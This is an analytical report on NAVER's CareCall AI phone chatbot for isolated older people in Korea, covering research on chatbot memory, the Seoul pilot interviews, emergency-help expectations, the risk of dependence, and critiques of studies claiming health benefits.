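One common safeguard is to let people delete what a chatbot has stored about them. Jo and colleagues worry that a user might do this to hide a serious illness from the authorities. Deletion conflicts less with health monitoring than they suggest, because CareCall's emergency alerts and health marks come from the transcript of each call, not from the chatbot's memory. A user could in principle stop the chatbot from mentioning his blood pressure while officials kept their own record of it.

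Guo, He and Quan (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Before Bringing It Up* between permission to keep information, permission to use it and permission to mention it. They interviewed 14 users of AI companions and other virtual characters, and these users' complaints resemble those of CareCall's users. One was happily singing karaoke when her AI companion asked if she was okay, because she had been feeling low two days earlier.

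Guo and colleagues wrote instructions for a model to check whether each memory is still valid, permitted, useful, timely and no broader than the facts support. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. For example, the model might ask the man with high blood pressure whether he had taken his medication, without naming his condition. He told Jo and colleagues he would prefer that question.

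Two language models compared replies written with and without these instructions in 400 pairs. GPT-6 Pro preferred the reply written with the instructions in 36.5% of pairs and the one written without them in 21.3%. Fable 5.1 preferred the reply with the instructions in 50.8% and the one without in 28.0%. The remaining pairs were ties. The two models agreed on only 220 of the 400 pairs, and no people rated the replies, so it is unclear whether users would notice an improvement.

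### Rewriting memories instead of deleting them

Kang, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update*, object to the DELETE and REPLACE operations themselves. When a user recovers from COVID, DELETE removes every trace of the infection, and when a user comes home from travelling in Europe, REPLACE removes the trip. They instead had GPT-4 merge the old and new sentences into memories such as "I traveled to Europe". In their method, memories also record what the user felt and why.

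Human judges preferred the merged memories to those made with the four operations in 76% of votes. However, Kang and colleagues had GPT-4 carry out the four operations and applied them to general conversations, so the comparison doesn't directly test NAVER's system. Merging also introduced errors in 6 of 70 updated memories. One user had already been to Jeonju and planned to visit Damyang, but the merged memory recorded a plan to visit Jeonju. The four operations can lose a fact, but they can't garble one in this way because they only keep or discard whole sentences. For a health service, a false memory about medication could be worse than a missing one.

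Even an accurate memory doesn't ensure good follow-up. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) simulated long conversations between an assistant with memory and users modelled on 22 real people's chat histories. Halfway through, the simulated user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The assistant rarely gave harmful advice, but it often left out support that clinicians expected, most commonly checking on the user afterwards or planning next steps. When the user didn't mention the crisis again, the assistant left out some expected support in 59% of the sessions that followed suicidal thoughts and 83% of those that followed anxiety. When the user brought it up again, the figures fell to 31% and 67%.

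## What users, staff and developers found in practice

When a user tells the chatbot about a problem, any help has to come from people. In their 2023 study, Jo and colleagues looked at how this worked in Seoul by talking to users, teleoperators and NAVER's developers.

### The Seoul pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2022 with 301 users. About 87% received National Basic Livelihood Security, a benefit for households below half the median income. Officials who already looked after the users had recommended them. The teleoperators worked 16 hours a week, and the five the researchers interviewed each monitored 20 to 28 users.

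The researchers observed six focus groups that the city government held with 14 users, then interviewed five users, five teleoperators and ten developers. They count 34 participants, but they recruited the five interviewed users from the focus groups, so there were probably 29 different people. About a third of them worked on CareCall at NAVER, which also employed two of the study's authors.

The 14 users in the study had all missed no more than a week of calls, so it left out people who had dropped out or had stopped answering because they disliked CareCall. Twelve of the 14 were men. All of them had used the service for only about two months and knew it would end a month later. The researchers read no call logs and relied on what people remembered. Their study is therefore a good source on what kinds of problems came up, though a poor guide to how often they occurred.

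### Less repetition and some company

One teleoperator, who had 26 users, doubted that she could have phoned them all twice a week herself. She said that people wander off the subject and a call can last half an hour. At that length, the 52 weekly calls would take 26 hours, ten more than she worked. Recordings of 52 CareCall calls last about two hours. But Seoul hired her for the pilot, so she had not tried making all the calls herself.

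The teleoperators also learned more from the recordings than they would have from a checklist. One learned which users had jobs and friends and which spent most of the day in bed with depression, and she worried less about the first group. Two teleoperators heard users mention a hospital stay and phoned to ask about it. Setting priorities this way depends on what people choose to tell a machine, so a user who hides an illness may get less attention.

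Users mostly liked having someone to talk to, "even though it's a machine", as one said. A man who sketches was delighted when the chatbot said it wanted to learn to draw too, though that remark seems to conflict with NAVER's rule against implying that the chatbot has a body. Others complained that the chatbot, which had no memory in the version they used, kept saying "Oh, I see" and still felt like a stranger after weeks of calls.

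Some users preferred the chatbot to talking with people, partly because they couldn't disappoint it. One found it hard to turn down friends' dinner invitations when depressed. Another felt sorry for an official who had to phone at the weekend, presumably because the official had been too busy during the week. A third found officials' calls perfunctory, as officials asked one or two questions and then said goodbye.

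Some of the testimony about loneliness, however, concerns calls from people rather than the chatbot. A teleoperator said that a few users cried when she phoned and told her they wouldn't otherwise have spoken a word that day. Seoul's users received calls from both the chatbot and teleoperators, so the study can't separate the comfort each provided.

### Emergency help

Many users were afraid of dying alone. One was so afraid of this that they had signed up for check-up calls from a welfare centre, a health centre and a church. Another had had a stroke the year before and feared having a second one while alone. They wanted CareCall to recognise an emergency and call for help by itself.

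The developers decided against this because they didn't trust the detection enough. One designer said the team did not want to sign a contract promising to detect emergencies and then miss even one. Catching every emergency would be very hard. A system that caught 95% of the emergencies users mentioned would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of catching all of them in a set of 100.

Better detection would solve only part of the problem, because CareCall monitors users only during calls. Two three-minute calls cover six of the 10,080 minutes in a week. If someone has a stroke an hour after a call, the system may not detect a problem until the next call goes unanswered.

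Users could easily have thought that CareCall can send help. In *Using AI tele-companion Service for the single-person*, Kim, Ok and colleagues at NAVER list immediate connection to the city's agencies as one of the Seoul service's aims. In Haeundae, 95% of the people surveyed thought CareCall would help if they had a safety problem, according to the ethics report that NAVER wrote with Seoul National University. Someone who believes this too firmly might wait for the next call instead of phoning an ambulance. Jo and colleagues report no such case, but they did not measure missed emergencies. Officials already explain at enrolment that the caller is an AI, and they could also explain that it can't send help.

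### Meals, repairs and someone to go to the doctor with

Users also asked for things CareCall was never meant to provide, such as free lunch deliveries, repairs to a refrigerator or a fan, and someone to go with them to the doctor. One teleoperator recalled that the chatbot suggested seeing a doctor when a user said they were ill and short of money and asked to talk to a person who could help.

How users' requests were handled depended on who monitored the calls. In some municipalities, welfare officers did, and a developer recalled that they noticed a user's need for meals and arranged for the person to join a food programme. In Seoul, the monitors were part-time teleoperators from outside the welfare department, who could only sympathise and pass the request on.

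The developers worried that such requests would add to officials' work, and wanted to keep CareCall to checking whether people were well. Their worry is understandable, but the two are hard to separate, because a welfare office wouldn't consider someone who can't afford a doctor to be well. The open-ended conversation was supposed to bring out such problems, and it did. Seoul lacked a quick way to get a request from the person who heard it to someone with the authority to act on it.

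Jo and colleagues think the free conversation raised expectations. People may assume that a chatbot able to talk about anything can also do anything, and when it calls on behalf of the local government, they may take it for a way to reach every public service. In *Incorporating Multi-Stakeholder Perspectives in Evaluating and Auditing of Health Chatbots*, Jo, Kim and colleagues therefore want audits of such systems to help make clear to everyone involved what they can and can't do. NAVER's publicity hasn't always helped with this. *CLOVA CareCall research paper 1* (Kim, 2024), a summary of the Seoul study written for NAVER's website by one of the study's authors, mentions neither the requests for services nor the wish for emergency help.

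### Questions that free conversation could not guarantee

Some local government officials asked NAVER to build a dementia screening questionnaire into the calls, and others wanted the chatbot to ask every user about taking medicine. According to Kim, they were thinking of a chatbot that follows a script. The developers could make a question more likely to come up by training the model on more conversations that included it, but they couldn't guarantee that it would.

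Skipping a question matters much more in a screening test than in a friendly chat. If training made the chatbot ask each required question 90% of the time, it would ask all the questions in a ten-question test in only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of calls. Even in those calls, it might not keep to the exact wording.

Municipalities also wanted CareCall for different groups, including healthy older adults in Gwangju and people with early dementia in Ilsan. One designer said that adapting the chatbot to a new group was almost like making the example conversations from scratch, because the same reply may not suit everyone. She explained that if a user complains of a backache, the chatbot is likely to reply that it happens as we age, which is fine for someone in their 70s but odd for someone in their 40s. It might tell a user who feels forgetful that it forgets things too, when a person with early dementia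 may need further questions.

In January 2023, NAVER added severe weather warnings, which brought task-oriented dialogue into the free conversation. If a user says he is staying in because of the cold, the chatbot can mention the cold wave warning and advise him to keep his pipes from freezing.

This answers the complaint in principle, because CareCall now raises a subject in response to an event outside the conversation. But the officials had not asked about weather. At launch, medication guidance and news of welfare benefits were still only planned. Three years later, NAVER (2026) listed the feature's uses as disaster guidance, damage checks and policy notifications, but not dementia screening. Some notices besides weather warnings therefore seem to have been added.

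Screening is also harder than passing on a notice, because the chatbot would have to ask each question in its set wording, understand the answer over the phone and score it correctly. Language models follow instructions much better than they did in 2022, so asking the questions should no longer be the main obstacle. But someone would still have to show that scores from phone calls agree with scores from a clinic, especially for people who are hard of hearing.

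### Dependence and human contact

In their 2022 paper on the chatbot's role, Bae and colleagues warned that users might become emotionally dependent on such a system. The Seoul study raises a related concern, that calls from a machine could replace contact with people. One user expected that some people would see less of others because of CareCall. Jo and colleagues also cite earlier research on care technology, which suggests that relatives may visit less often if they know a machine is monitoring the person.

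Some users were relieved to talk to something without feelings. An undemanding call may help a depressed person through a bad week, but it may also make it easier to keep avoiding friends. Interviews after two months can't show which happens more often.

In Seoul, the chatbot's calls came on top of those from officials, and the teleoperators' follow-up calls added more human contact. This is the best argument that CareCall need not isolate anyone. But that was a three-month pilot, and a permanent service faces different pressures because local governments buy it partly to save labour. The Yonsei researchers' survey of institutions found only small savings on phone calls, which suggests that most officials had not stopped phoning. The researchers also counted fewer home visits as a benefit because they save staff time, but for someone who lives alone, a cancelled visit may be the loss of human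 contact that critics fear.

In its ethics report, NAVER responds to the concern that talking to an AI could make loneliness worse. It says CareCall relieves loneliness by expressing empathy and encouragement, and cites the Haeundae survey, in which 89.9% of respondents felt comforted and 94.9% wanted to continue. The report does not give the number of respondents. The figures are good evidence that people liked the calls, but a user who had become dependent on them would give the same answers. To find out whether the calls reduce human contact, NAVER would have to ask users how often they see or speak to other people, both before the calls start and some months later.

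The report also quotes a participant who was tired of people whose only advice was to see a doctor, and was moved by CareCall's continuing concern. A user in Seoul complained that CareCall always asked, "Have you seen a doctor?"

Dependence has also become an issue with other Korean care devices. In June 2026, the newspaper Segye Ilbo ran a feature on older people who rely on AI companions. It discussed Chorongi, an AI plush doll that 124 local governments use. People could become much more attached to a doll in their home than to a few minutes on the phone each week, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

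### Effects on health

Two studies have tried to measure what CareCall does for people's health, and both have ties to NAVER. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists NAVER Cloud among its authors' affiliations. It followed 80 people with dementia in Seongdong, a district of Seoul. Their average age was 80, and 59 of them lived alone. CareCall phoned them twice a week for 31 weeks, and the researchers tested them before and after.

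| Test | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (0–15, lower is better) | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Memory (0–10, higher is better) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention (0–5, higher is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Language (0–4, higher is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The changes in depression and memory were statistically significant. Of the 34 participants who began with symptoms of major depression, 15 improved to a milder category or to none.

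The title credits CareCall with these improvements, but the study had no control group, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. People who score very badly on one day tend to score somewhat better on another, which probably accounts for part of the improvement among the 34. This explanation is less convincing for the whole group, because the researchers didn't select participants for depression. Other care, a change in medication or attention from the dementia centre's staff could also have helped. Memory scores can also rise because people have taken the test before. The title doesn't mention that the median attention score among the 17 men fell from 3 to 2.

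The drop in depression is large enough to justify a controlled trial, in which some participants would wait several months for the calls. The result also matters commercially because NAVER wants to expand CareCall into dementia prevention, among other areas, as 유 reported in November 2026.

Research on similar Korean services has some of the same weaknesses. In *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, Jang, Ji and colleagues tested a different voice service, also without a comparison group. In *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) call their study of a companion robot preliminary. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), an entry in the ISRCTN register of clinical studies, covers a completed Korean study of AI care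 calls, though the service may not be CareCall.

NAVER published the second study of CareCall, by Yonsei University, in 2026. The researchers used difference-in-differences: they took the change over time in regions that adopted CareCall and subtracted the change in regions that did not, which removes any trend the two groups share. They report a 44.2% reduction in solitary deaths among people aged 60 and over and a 9.2% reduction in emergency room visits.

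The study describes the first of these results in two ways. Its summary reports a significant reduction in solitary deaths, but a later passage explains that the rate rose less in the adopting regions. A much smaller rise can leave the final rate only slightly lower. For example, if the rate rose from 10 to 11.8 per 100,000 people elsewhere and from 10 to 11 in the adopting regions, the rise would be 44% smaller, but the final rate would be only 7% lower.

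If solitary deaths were 44% lower, CareCall is very unlikely to be the only cause. It had about 230 users per adopting municipality in 2024, and a typical municipality has tens of thousands of residents over 60. To explain the whole difference, those users would have to include nearly half of the people who would otherwise have died alone, and the calls would have to prevent almost all of those deaths. That is implausible even if officials chose the people at greatest risk. Local governments that buy CareCall probably take other measures against solitary deaths at the same time, and the method can't separate the effects of measures that start together.

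The study also estimates the value of CareCall's benefits at 14.4 billion won, based on a survey of the institutions that use it. The largest share comes from preventing suicides and solitary deaths. To calculate that share, the researchers multiplied the number of risks that staff said they had detected by the social cost of a death, which treats every detected risk as a death that CareCall alone prevented. They put the cost of a middle-aged person's suicide at about 444 million won, so 33 detected risks of that kind would be worth more than the whole 14.4 billion.
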